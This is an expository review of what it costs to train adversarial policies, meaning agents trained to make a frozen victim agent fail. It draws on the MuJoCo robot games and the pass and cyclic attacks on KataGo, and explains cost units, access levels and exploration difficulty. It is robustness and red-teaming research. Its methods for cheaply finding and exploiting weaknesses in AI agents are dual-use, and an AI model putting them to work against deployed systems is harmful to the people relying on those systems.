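# The cost of training adversarial policies, and the methods proposed to reduce it

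## Adversarial policies and how the cost of finding one is counted

An adversarial policy is an agent trained to make another specific agent, the victim, fail by acting in their shared environment. Examples include a simulated robot that wins a blocking game by lying on the ground, and a Go player that loses to amateurs but beats one of the strongest Go programs in the world. The standard method is to train the attacker from random weights, using reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the victim. This can take millions of moves, and usually has to be repeated for a new or repaired victim. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce this work, but they measure it in different units, and a method that reduces one measure can increase another.

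Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each timestep the agent receives the state of its environment (such as the angles of a robot's joints or the stones on a board), chooses an action, and gets a number called the reward. The environment then moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities over actions. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to raise the expected total reward, with later rewards usually discounted slightly. A value function gives that expected total for any state, assuming the agent follows a given policy from then on. An episode is one complete run, such as a whole game of Go. Training is model-free when the agent learns only from what happened in play, without a model that predicts what would happen next.

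### Acting in front of the victim, or tampering with its inputs

Early attacks on such agents came from research on image classifiers, where a small, carefully computed change to the pixels makes the network misclassify a picture. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) pointed out that an attacker can seldom change a working system's inputs directly. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping in front of the car, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels. Similarly, a trader can affect a rival's data feed only by placing orders. The attacker in their paper is therefore an ordinary participant, who can influence which real situations the victim observes but cannot falsify the observations.

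The two kinds of attack also run up their costs at different times. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, separate attacks that solve a fresh optimisation problem for every input they alter from attacks that learn a strategy once and then reuse it. For the simplest method of altering an input, the price is one forward and one backward pass through the victim's network; without access to gradients it is typically hundreds or thousands of queries, each time. A learned attacker needs nearly all of its computation before the first real game. (Schott and colleagues use "adversarial policy" for any learned attack, including one that learns to distort the victim's inputs. The narrower sense, an agent restricted to its own legal actions, is the one Gleave and colleagues introduced.)

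Beating the victim does not by itself make a policy adversarial, because a better player trained for longer could also win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore look for a cycle in which the attacker beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the attacker. They also track the attacker's training and inference time, since an attack that needs more of both than the victim did would be of little interest.

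### A frozen victim turns the game into a one-player problem

Gleave and colleagues describe the situation as a two-player Markov game. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions for each player, a reward function for each player, and a transition function $T$. Given the current state $s$, the attacker's action $a$ and the victim's action $a_v$, the function $T$ returns a probability for each possible next state. Now freeze the victim, so that its weights, and with them its policy $\pi_v$, stay the same while the attacker trains. From the attacker's side the game collapses into a single-agent decision problem with its own transition function:

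$$T_a(s,a) = T(s,a,a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s).$$

Written out as probabilities, this is an average over what the victim might do:

$$T_a(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s,a,a_v).$$

The reward function incorporates the victim's policy in the same way, so the victim is part of the attacker's environment. The attacker looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward.

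An attacker may know $T$ perfectly and still not know $T_a$. Suppose a blocker faces a runner. The blocker knows from the rules that they collide if both step left, and that the runner gets past if it steps right. Whether the blocker should step left depends on how often this particular runner goes left from this particular position. If the runner does so nine times in ten, $T_a$ gives a collision a probability of 0.9 when the blocker steps left, and the attacker can't work out that number from the rules. It has to estimate the probability from play, for every kind of position it might want to steer towards. This is why the attacker needs reinforcement learning, and it accounts for most of the training cost.

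The formula assumes that the victim's action depends only on the current state. In three of the four robot games that Gleave and colleagues used, however, the victims had recurrent networks, which carry memory from one timestep to the next. The reduction still works if that memory counts as part of the state, but an attacker that observes only the victim's behaviour cannot see that part.

Freezing the victim is fairly realistic. As Gleave and colleagues note, developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then fix its weights so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. If the victim keeps learning, $T_a$ changes while the attacker trains. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) compares the two cases. The attacker minimises the victim's payoff in both, but in adversarial training the victim is also trained to maximise it at the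 same time.

To compute its reward at every step, the attacker must be able to tell how well the victim is doing. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that most work on adversarial policies assumes the attacker sees the whole environment, including the victim's progress on its task. This assumption causes no difficulty in a two-player game, but it is demanding on a road with many vehicles, and timestep counts do not reflect it.

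### What the attacker can see

An attacker with black-box access sees only the actions the victim takes in play. Gleave and colleagues allow unlimited access of this kind. Grey-box access, as Wang and colleagues use the term, lets the attacker run the victim's network on any input, including positions that have never occurred in a game, without access to its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the victim has at least grey-box access. White-box access adds the weights or the internal activations. For example, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, trained attackers that observe the victim's internal state and the state of the world at every timestep.

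Other authors define these categories differently. *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts an attacker as grey-box if it has partial knowledge of the victim's parameters, structure or training method, which is a much looser condition. Schott and colleagues' survey classes querying a network through an interface as black-box, whereas Wang and colleagues call that access grey-box. Two costs reported for "black-box" attacks may therefore involve attackers with quite different capabilities.

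An attacker's access to the victim can drastically change how much training it needs. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case, in which an attacker who holds the victim's weights can copy them, play the victim against itself, and win half the games with no training.

### Best responses, and why a trained attacker sets only a lower bound

A best response is the policy that does as well as possible against one fixed opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect play by both sides gives a definite expected result, the value of the game. An agent's exploitability is how much more a best response gains against it than that value. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall for a policy $\pi$ as

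$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi)),$$

where $v^*$ is the value of the game to the player using $\pi$, $b(\pi)$ is a best response, and $v(\pi, b(\pi))$ is what $\pi$ earns against it. (They then average over the two seats.)

In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the value of the game is 0. Suppose the victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An attacker that always plays paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. No other strategy does better, so the victim's exploitability is 0.25. If training stops early, with an attacker that plays paper half the time and rock half the time, the attacker gains only 0.125 per round, because rock breaks even against this victim. That result shows only that the victim's exploitability is at least 0.125.

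A trained attacker may fall short of the best possible one. Computing a true best response means going through the whole game tree, which is infeasible for Go, with its roughly $10^{170}$ positions. Timbers and colleagues measured the shortfall in games small enough to check. In Leduc poker, a very simplified form of poker, an attacker built on a neural network won about 86 per cent of what a true best response would win against a random player, and 93 per cent against a trained one. In a much larger poker game, it won only 69 per cent of what was possible against a player that always calls, which is a very simple strategy. In chess, it learned to beat an early version of the victim but none of the later ones. Timbers and colleagues attribute this to the attacker never winning a game to learn from. That seems right, since even the full-strength victim could not beat the stronger settings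 of the chess program Stockfish. A failed attempt to train an attacker is therefore weak evidence that the victim is safe.

Exploitability also doesn't reflect how hard a weakness is to find. By this measure, a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is as bad as one that resigns on move one, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest asking how hard the exploit is to learn. Tseng and colleagues formalize this idea as training-compute robustness, the least computation needed to train an attacker that beats the victim at a stated rate while using no more computation per move than the victim does. Nobody can search all possible training methods, so each successful attack gives only an upper bound on that minimum. A method that needs less computation lowers the bound, and with it the estimate of the victim's robustness.

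### The units of cost

Papers most often measure training in environment interactions, each of which is one timestep of play between attacker and victim, though some count episodes or games instead. A method is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer interactions to reach a given level of success. Papers need to state that level, because a run that stops at a 60 per cent win rate will appear more efficient than one that continues to 95 per cent. The natural comparison is the from-scratch baseline, which is model-free training from random weights against a frozen black-box victim, without a warm start (weights from an earlier attacker) or a curriculum (an ordered series of easier victims to practise on).

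A victim query is one evaluation of the victim's network, whether in real play or inside the attacker's planning. Queries can far outnumber timesteps. For example, a Go program examines many positions before each move, and users control how many by setting the number of visits. A single move by a victim with 4,096 visits can require thousands of network evaluations.

The Go studies measure computation in V100 GPU-days, each equal to one day of computation on an Nvidia V100 processor. Wang and colleagues trained on four other kinds of processor and converted their usage to V100 GPU-days by timing how fast each one generated games. Wall-clock time is how long training takes from start to finish. Adding machines shortens it but leaves the number of GPU-days unchanged.

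An invented example shows how different units of cost can rank the same two methods differently. The first method learns only by playing, and needs 10 million timesteps with one victim query each. The second looks ahead by making 50 extra queries before every move, and needs 1 million timesteps. Episodes last 100 timesteps, each query takes one millisecond, and everything runs in sequence on one machine. Each timestep of the environment takes one millisecond in a fast simulator or 20 milliseconds in a slow one. All other computation is assumed to take no time.

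| | Only plays | Looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Timesteps | 10 million | 1 million |
| Episodes | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Victim queries | 10 million | 51 million |
| Time, fast simulator | 5.6 hours | 14.4 hours |
| Time, slow simulator | 58 hours | 20 hours |

A paper could truthfully report the planner as ten times more sample-efficient. With the fast simulator it is also more than twice as slow.

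Counting games and counting computation can give very different results. The strongest attacker of Wang and colleagues was trained with 14 per cent of the computation used to train its victim but less than 2 per cent as many games, because late in training it faced victims that searched heavily before each move. Tseng and colleagues deliberately trained their attackers for longer against victims with less search, accepting lower sample efficiency because each game took much less computation.

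When an attack's compute is given as a percentage of the victim's training compute, the result depends on an estimate of the latter. Wang and colleagues estimated that their victim took at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days to train, while Tseng and colleagues later estimated 21,681 for the same network. The same attack is therefore listed as 14 per cent in one paper and 10 per cent in the other.

### Who pays

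When people test a system before release, a failed search shows only that they found no adversarial policy with that much effort. A cheaper method lets them search harder, or test more versions, for the same money. Which unit they should count depends on their set-up. A developer with a fast simulator and a copy of the victim can run many timesteps, and will mostly be concerned with the cost of computing. Someone probing a live system or a physical robot needs to limit the number of interactions. Cheaper attacks also help people with bad intentions, and Timbers and colleagues mention automated trading strategies as a possible target.

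Anyone who retrains a victim against its attackers has to run the attack repeatedly. Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned a victim until it resisted the attacker that had beaten it, then ran the same attack again and got a new attacker that won at least as often. Tseng and colleagues went through nine rounds of this kind with a Go program and found that the attacks were the bottleneck, using 18 times as much computation as the defence. At that ratio, halving the computation used by the attacks would cut the total from 19 units to 10, while eliminating the defence's computation would save only one unit.

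## What training an attacker from scratch involves and costs

Anyone who attacks a victim again after every repair pays for the same basic procedure each time. In the simplest form, which Gleave and colleagues used, it goes like this:

1. Give the attacker's network random weights, so that it begins by acting more or less at random.
2. Let it play the frozen victim until there is a batch of experience to learn from. Gleave and colleagues ran eight games in parallel and gathered 16,384 timesteps per batch.
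3. Reward the attacker only when an episode ends. The reward is positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie, and every earlier timestep earns nothing.
4. Adjust the attacker's weights so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely, and the rest less likely. The victim's weights stay as they are.
5. Discard the batch and return to step 2 with the updated attacker.

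A run of 20 million timesteps goes round this loop about 1,220 times.

Step 4 uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. For each action in the batch, PPO estimates an advantage, which is how much better things went than the attacker's value function had predicted. It then changes the weights to increase the batch average of the following quantity, a rearranged form of the objective that Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, state:

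$$L_t = \begin{cases} A_t \min(r_t,\, 1+\epsilon) & \text{if } A_t \ge 0, \\ A_t \max(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon) & \text{if } A_t < 0. \end{cases}$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage at timestep $t$. The ratio $r_t$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that played the batch, and $\epsilon$ sets how far that ratio can move from 1 before moving it further stops increasing the objective. Suppose a blocker stepped left when its policy gave that step a probability of 0.20, and the advantage was positive. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability increases this action's term in the objective until the probability reaches 0.24, after which the term is flat. If the advantage had been negative, lowering the probability would have increased the term until the probability reached 0.16.

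The limit is needed because the advantages describe how the old policy performed, and they become unreliable once the attacker behaves very differently. With the limit in place, the attacker can train on the same batch more than once. Gleave and colleagues went through each batch four times, splitting it into four portions each time, for 16 weight updates per batch and about 19,500 in a full run. After the four passes, the data are out of date and the attacker has to play more games.

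### Four games between simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues' victims were agents that Trapit Bansal and colleagues had released in 2018. Bansal's group had trained them in pairs for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps, with each agent playing against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. The games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each robot observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints.

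| Game | How the attacker wins | Victims | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | As a blocker, it keeps a runner from the finish line | 1 | 86% wins |
| Kick and Defend | As a goalkeeper, it keeps the ball out and stays near the goal | 3 | Beats the ordinary opponents' win rate against most victims |
| Sumo Humans | It is still standing after the victim has fallen | 3 | Strong against one victim; 62% and 45% wins against the others |
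| Sumo Ants | The same, with four-legged robots | 4 | Poor |

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker won 86 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the ordinary blocker that Bansal's group had trained. The attacker lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over, often without contact. To check that the runner was reacting to what it observed, Gleave and colleagues replaced its reading of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. This blinded runner beat the attacker in 99 per cent of episodes but did worse than before against the ordinary blocker.

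The sumo attackers could not use this tactic, because a wrestler that falls over loses. Against Sumo Humans victims they learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of episodes while trying to tackle the kneeling attacker. The other two coped better, and the attackers' win rates of 62 and 45 per cent were below those of ordinary opponents.

Measuring what the training achieved also requires knowing how often an untrained opponent wins. Gleave and colleagues tested an opponent that acted at random and one that applied no force to its joints. Both won less than 1 per cent of the time in You Shall Not Pass and in the sumo games, so nearly all of the trained blocker's wins in You Shall Not Pass were due to training. In Kick and Defend they won as often as 30 to 50 per cent of the time, presumably because the kicker often misses without any interference, so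 a goalkeeper's win rate there overstates what it learned.

### Which runs to count

Each attacker trained for 20 million timesteps, which took about eight hours on four cores of an Intel server processor. This works out to about 32 core-hours, at roughly 700 timesteps per second. Gleave and colleagues chose 20 million after finding that further training brought diminishing returns. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps, so each attacker trained for between 1.5 and 2.9 per cent as many.

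This figure covers a single run. Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers against each victim, differing only in their random seed (the number that fixes the initial weights and other chance events), and reported win rates for the best of the five. Five runs take 100 million timesteps and 160 core-hours, which is about 7 to 15 per cent of the victim's training. The 55 runs against all 11 victims used 1.1 billion timesteps, about as many as it took to train one of the more heavily trained victims.

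The amount of training needed depends on what the attacker is for. Someone who needs only one working attacker can stop at the first successful run. If two in five runs succeed, that takes 2.5 runs on average, or 50 million timesteps. Someone who wants the strongest available test of a victim has to finish all five runs, or 100 million timesteps, before choosing an attacker.

Finding good training settings takes additional compute. Gleave and colleagues tested 100 random combinations of learning rate, batch size and three other settings on Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans. They don't state how long each trial lasted. If each ran for the full 20 million timesteps, the search took 2 billion, more than any of the victims had trained for; if each ran for a tenth of that, it took 200 million. They used the chosen settings against every victim, so they didn't have to repeat the search for each one,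 but a researcher moving to an unfamiliar game may well have to search again.

However, the 680 to 1,360 million timesteps also leave out any tuning and failed runs on the victims' side. The headline comparison is between one finished attacker and one finished victim, which is fair as long as readers don't take it for the training compute of the whole project.

### The attack on KataGo

Training an attacker took much more compute in Go. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, an open-source program from 2019 that was the strongest publicly available Go player at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with tree search. Even without the search, its network plays about as well as a top-100 European player.

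The attackers started from random weights, partly because the attack assumed no access to the victim's weights. Wang and colleagues also wanted them to explore odd strategies, and a copy of KataGo would tend to become a slightly better Go player instead. However, a random network loses practically every game against KataGo, so a reward for winning gives it almost nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues added a curriculum of progressively stronger victims and a tree search that runs the victim's network to anticipate its moves, which requires grey-box access. They also kept KataGo's extra training targets, such as predicting who will own each point on the board, so that the attacker could learn from games it lost. Training from scratch without these aids would presumably have cost more than the figures below.

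Their pass attacker secures one corner and leaves some stones scattered through the area that KataGo controls. KataGo passes as if the game were won, and the attacker passes too, which ends the game. Under the scoring rules in use, the stray enemy stones prevent KataGo from counting that area, so it loses. Wang and colleagues defend the use of these rules against the objection that human players would agree to remove those stones and give KataGo the win. They note that KataGo had trained under variants of these rules, was configured to play by them, and had its options for human-style play switched off.

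The pass attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo searched with only 8 visits per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15 per cent, unless it spent far more computation simulating KataGo's search. Wang and colleagues then added a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could change the result. The pass attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

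Repeating the attack on the patched program produced the cyclic attacker. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring and then captures the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. With no search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 95.7 per cent of games. Even at 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Both attackers lose to human amateurs.

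| Attacker | V100 GPU-days | Share of KataGo's training | KataGo's visits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass attacker | 20.4 | 0.13% | No search | 99.9% |
| Cyclic attacker, early checkpoint | 749.6 | 4.7% | 4,096 | 64.6% |
| Cyclic attacker, later checkpoint | 1,206.2 | 7.6% | 4,096 | 94% |
| Cyclic attacker, strongest checkpoint | 2,223.2 | 14.0% | 4,096 | 95.7% |

Between the first two cyclic checkpoints, 457 GPU-days of training raised the win rate by 29 points, while the next 1,017 GPU-days raised it by less than two. Some of that later training probably had benefits that a test at 4,096 visits wouldn't measure, because the attacker was by then practising against victims with up to 131,072 visits. But about half of the total computation would have been enough to show that KataGo can be beaten at a superhuman setting, and even the 4.7 per cent checkpoint won most of its games.

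### Cheap beside the victim, expensive in itself

Training the cyclic attacker took 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo, which is still a large amount. KataGo's training took at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days, or more than 43 years on one GPU, and the cyclic attacker's would have taken six years on the same GPU. At an assumed price of one dollar per GPU-hour, training the cyclic attacker would cost about $53,000, and training the pass attacker roughly $490. A robot attacker's 32 core-hours would cost $1.60 at an assumed five cents each.

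After only 513 V100 GPU-days of training, an earlier version of KataGo was already beating ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Training the cyclic attacker took 433 per cent of the computation used to train that superhuman Go player, though an attack on the earlier network might have needed less. A low percentage of the victim's training computation can mean that the attack was efficient, or that the victim's developers used a great deal of computation for their last gains in strength.

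The percentage also refers to one attack on one version of the victim. If each attack from scratch took 14 per cent of the computation used to train the original victim, attacking 20 versions would take 2.8 times that computation. At the robots' single-run figure of 3 per cent, it would take 60 per cent.

Gleave's simulator ran 20 million timesteps in a working day. A physical robot taking 20 actions per second would need more than 11 days of continuous operation to complete the same number, and it would have to fall and get up again many times.

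### Costs reported in 2025 and 2026

More recent papers measure the training an attacker needs from scratch in different units. The largest count comes from the video game StarCraft II. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the attackers control neutral soldiers that take no part in the fight between the victim's squad and the game's built-in opponent. On a map with eight soldiers per side, two attackers trained with the conventional reward, the negative of the victim's, needed 18 million episodes to converge. The paper's own reward, based on visible signs of the victim's failure, such as damage to its squad or delay in its task, reduced this to 2 million.

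Each episode contains many timesteps. Even at 20 per episode, 18 million episodes would come to 360 million timesteps, 18 times as many as a robot attacker used.

The ninefold saving is harder to interpret. When the two runs converged, the conventional reward had cut the victim's win rate by about 20 per cent and the new one by about 80. The slower attacker never matched the faster one, so the gap at equal success would be wider still. But the saving was measured on the map where the conventional method did worst. The researchers found that attackers trained more slowly on this map, where the victim's task was easy, than on harder ones. On their hardest map, both rewards cut the victim's win rate by about 90 per cent.

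Two other papers itemise their computing, although both seem to study attackers that distort the victim's inputs, which is a different and probably easier learning problem. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) gives the more detailed breakdown, with 109 GPU-hours for training victims, 10 for training attackers and 72 for evaluating the attackers by playing them against the victims. Training the attackers took 9 per cent as many GPU-hours as training the victims, which is in the same range as the figures above. Evaluation took about seven times as many GPU-hours as training the attackers, so an estimate that covers only training would omit most of the computing spent on them.

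*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) used about 8,292 CPU-hours per environment to test six methods of training robust agents against learned attackers. If a CPU-hour means one core for one hour, that is enough to train about 259 of Gleave's attackers. The total excludes the search for good settings. To save effort in that search, the researchers dropped agents that performed badly without an attack, tested the rest against 20 randomly chosen attackers, and used the full set of attackers only on the agents that passed both steps.

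### When the search finds nothing

The compute required puts pressure on testers to stop early, and they may then miss a weakness by chance. If each run has a one in five chance of finding a winning attacker, five independent runs will all fail with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33 per cent. Bringing that below 5 per cent takes 14 runs, or 280 million timesteps at 20 million per run. Running more seeds also helps only if the method can find the weakness at all.

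The attack's low win rates in sumo are consistent with several explanations. Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the attacker controls more of what the victim observes. Ants were harder to beat than humanoids, which fits this idea because an ant's joint positions take 15 numbers to describe and a humanoid's take 24. But a four-legged robot is also harder to knock over than a two-legged one, and the attack may have needed more training or a better reward.

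Jiang and colleagues found evidence that the reward can matter. They compared a Gleave-style attacker, which receives only a win-or-loss signal, with one that uses rewards written by a language model and trains more on the victim's most vulnerable moments. The second method raised the attacker's win rate from 37 to 65 per cent in the humanoid sumo game, from 51 to 85 per cent in You Shall Not Pass, and from 68 to 91 per cent in Kick and Defend. A tester using only the Gleave-style attacker would have judged the sumo victim fairly safe.

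Jiang and colleagues give no total number of timesteps, but their method may have used considerably more computation than training with the plain reward, because it first trains attackers on 16 candidate rewards. Its 85 per cent in You Shall Not Pass is also no better than the 86 per cent that Gleave and colleagues had achieved with the plain reward. The 51 per cent may therefore reflect shorter training, different settings or a different victim. If the victims were alike, a robustness claim based on the 51 per cent would have greatly overstated the victim's robustness, since nominally the same attack on the same game had reached 86 per cent.

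Training an attacker until it stops improving is safer than fixing a budget in advance. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained PPO attackers to convergence against frozen victims, and they beat every type of victim more than half the time. They still succeeded 94 per cent of the time against victims from league training, in which an agent practises against a growing pool of opponents. That rate was only slightly lower than against some victims trained with ordinary PPO.

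Similar caution applies when attackers do worse against later versions of a victim. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) studies Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Attackers earned about 1.0 units per round against a version of Solly with 10,000 steps of training, but only about 0.25 against more advanced versions. The researchers conclude that Solly became harder to exploit, but they treat the attackers' scores as lower bounds. Solly may have lost weaknesses during training, or its remaining ones may have become too hard for this kind of attacker to find, and a tester with the same tools couldn't tell which.

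Another safeguard is to attack with several learning algorithms and keep the best result. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a study of very large populations of agents, trained three kinds of best-response learner and reported the maximum. The two weaker learners came within 3 per cent of the strongest on two tasks and within 6 per cent on another, and the last 50 of 200 training iterations changed the results by less than 1 per cent. These small differences make it unlikely that a low score is due to an unlucky run. They are weaker evidence that the three learners didn't all miss the same weakness, and the paper still calls its result a lower bound.

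Before the attack, KataGo had played tens of millions of training games against itself, and Go enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited either the pass weakness or the cyclic one. After the patch, the pass attacker lost 1,000 games in a row, which could have been mistaken for proof that the repair had worked. But the patched program still had the cyclic weakness, and exploiting it reliably took an attack that used about 100 times as much computation as the pass attacker.

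## Why the attacker needs so many interactions

The attacker in You Shall Not Pass trained for 20 million timesteps and ended up lying on the ground. Simply lying there almost never beats the runner, so the attacker needed the training to find the contortions that make this particular runner fall. That search is slow because an untrained attacker rarely wins, a win doesn't show which action caused it, and the attacker has to learn the victim's reactions by sampling them. In Go, each sample also takes a lot of compute.

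### Waiting for the first win

Let $p$ be the probability that an untrained attacker wins an episode, and $m$ the average number of episodes up to its first win. The attacker always plays one episode, and with probability $1-p$ it loses and is back where it started. So $m = 1 + (1-p)m$, which gives $m = 1/p$. An unlucky attacker waits longer. The chance of no win in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$, and for small $p$ this falls to 5 per cent at

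$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Suppose an exploit requires the right choice among three actions ten times in a row, and every other sequence loses. An attacker choosing at random gets all ten right with probability $1/3^{10}$. It needs 59,049 episodes on average to get its first win, and about 177,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one. At 100 timesteps per episode, that is 5.9 million and 17.7 million timesteps. Requiring an eleventh choice would triple both numbers.

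Until its first win, the attacker learns almost nothing unless it has something besides the result to learn from, as the Go attackers did. Every episode ends in the same loss, and once the value function predicts that loss, no action looks better or worse than predicted. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020) describes this kind of training as a random walk. Most of the objective surface is flat, so noise moves the weights without direction.

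Later wins come much faster. As a rough calculation, suppose each win lets PPO multiply the probability of every correct choice by 1.2, the point at which its clipping removes the incentive to go further. After one win, the attacker makes each correct choice with probability 0.4 instead of one third, and the average wait for the next win drops from 59,049 episodes to 9,537. The waits after that are 1,540, 249 and 40 episodes. The first wait makes up 84 per cent of the total, so anything that shortens it removes most of the cost. (This is optimistic, because it assumes that the attacker forgets nothing during the thousands of losses between wins.)

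Trying the sequences in order, without repeats, would help only a little. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that when only one sequence of actions earns a reward, an algorithm may have to try about half of all sequences for a 50% chance of finding it. In the example, that is about 29,500 episodes, compared with 40,900 for random choices.

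The attacker can need far fewer interactions if many sequences pass through the same few states. R-MAX, an algorithm that seeks out actions it hasn't tried, needs at most $S \times A \times T$ timesteps in an environment without chance, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the length of an episode. With 11 states, three actions and ten timesteps, that is 330. A game as large as Go has too many states for this bound to be useful.

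Ordinary deep reinforcement learning explores mostly at random, yet it often does much better than the worst case. To find out why, Laidlaw and colleagues mapped every state and transition in 155 deterministic environments, including 67 based on Atari games. In about two-thirds of them, an agent could play perfectly by always choosing the action with the best average result if it acted at random for the rest of the episode. PPO found a perfect policy within 5 million timesteps in 77 per cent of these environments, but in only 29 per cent of the others.

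Their explanation is that random play can show which action is better if the difference appears often enough. They define the effective horizon as, roughly, how many steps an agent must search exhaustively before random play reveals the best next action. The measure also accounts for the number of random playouts needed. In the ten-choice example, random play wins more often after the correct first move, but still only once in 19,683 episodes. If the first three correct moves were enough to make the victim lose one game in ten, a random attacker would win about once in 270 games and could improve from there.

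These environments have no randomness, whereas victims usually choose their actions with some, but *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the explanation to settings with chance. The explanation probably applies to attacks too, which would mean that an attacker needs few interactions to find a weakness if a crude version of the exploit sometimes works.

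The robot games may be of this kind. If an untrained blocker won 0.5 per cent of episodes and each lasted 500 timesteps, it would need about 300,000 timesteps for a 95 per cent chance of at least one win, or 1.5 per cent of its 20 million timesteps of training. Gleave and colleagues report only that the rate was below 1 per cent, so the first win may have taken much longer. But unless the rate was tiny, most of the training came after the first win.

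### One reward for a whole game

Once the attacker has won, it has to work out which of its actions helped, a problem that researchers call credit assignment. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, uses each episode to estimate how the weights $\theta$ should change:

$$\hat g = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_{\ge t}.$$

The gradient term points in the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely, and $R_{\ge t}$ is the total reward from timestep $t$ onwards. When the only reward comes at the end, $R_{\ge t}$ is the same for every action, apart from discounting. If a blocker wins a 100-step episode because of one well-timed roll, the algorithm reinforces all 100 actions. The irrelevant actions occur equally often in losses, so their effects cancel out over many episodes, but until then they add noise to the gradient estimate.

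Suppose the attacker chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 100 timesteps, and only one of these choices affects whether it wins. The attacker wins 55 per cent of episodes when it takes the better action at that timestep and 45 per cent when it takes the worse one. After 400 episodes, it has tried each action about 200 times at each timestep, and the measured difference in win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The real 10-point difference is only twice that, and four or five of the 99 irrelevant choices will show a difference at least as large by chance. After 1,600 episodes, the standard error is 2.5 points, and the choice that matters stands out clearly. If its effect were half as large, the attacker would need four times as many episodes.

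Noise in the gradient estimate is a bigger problem when wins are rare. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a chain in which the agent must repeatedly choose the right one of two actions. A wrong choice ends the episode with a reward of −1, and reaching the end gives 0. The policy's only parameter is the probability of choosing correctly. With ten choices and a probability of 0.5, the agent succeeds on average once in 1,024 episodes. The true gradient is about 0.02, but an estimate from a single episode has a variance of about 7.6. The agent needs roughly 20,000 episodes to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient, about 20 times as many as it needs on average for one success.

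Almost all of this noise comes from failed episodes. An agent that makes nine correct choices and then one mistake gets a reward of −1 for all ten, which pushes it away from the nine correct choices as well. If the agent measures each result against the loss it expected, a failure counts as 0 and a success as 1. Failed episodes then have no effect, and the number of episodes needed falls from 20,000 to about 1,000. PPO makes the same correction by subtracting the value function's prediction when it computes advantages.

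A good value function can also give credit before the episode ends. If it detects that the runner is about to fall, its estimate of the attacker's prospects jumps as soon as the decisive action takes effect. Under the settings that Gleave and colleagues used, an unexpected result at the end of an episode affects earlier actions with a weight that shrinks by a factor of $0.99 \times 0.95$ for each timestep further back. An action 50 timesteps before the end gets about 5 per cent of the credit, and one 100 timesteps before gets 0.2 per cent. The rest has to come from the value function, which starts with random weights and learns from the same episodes.

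The cyclic attacker in Go seems to have learned such a function. Wang and colleagues found that its forecasts of the result changed much more slowly than KataGo's. By the end of training, the attacker could presumably tell, long before the capture, which moves were helping.

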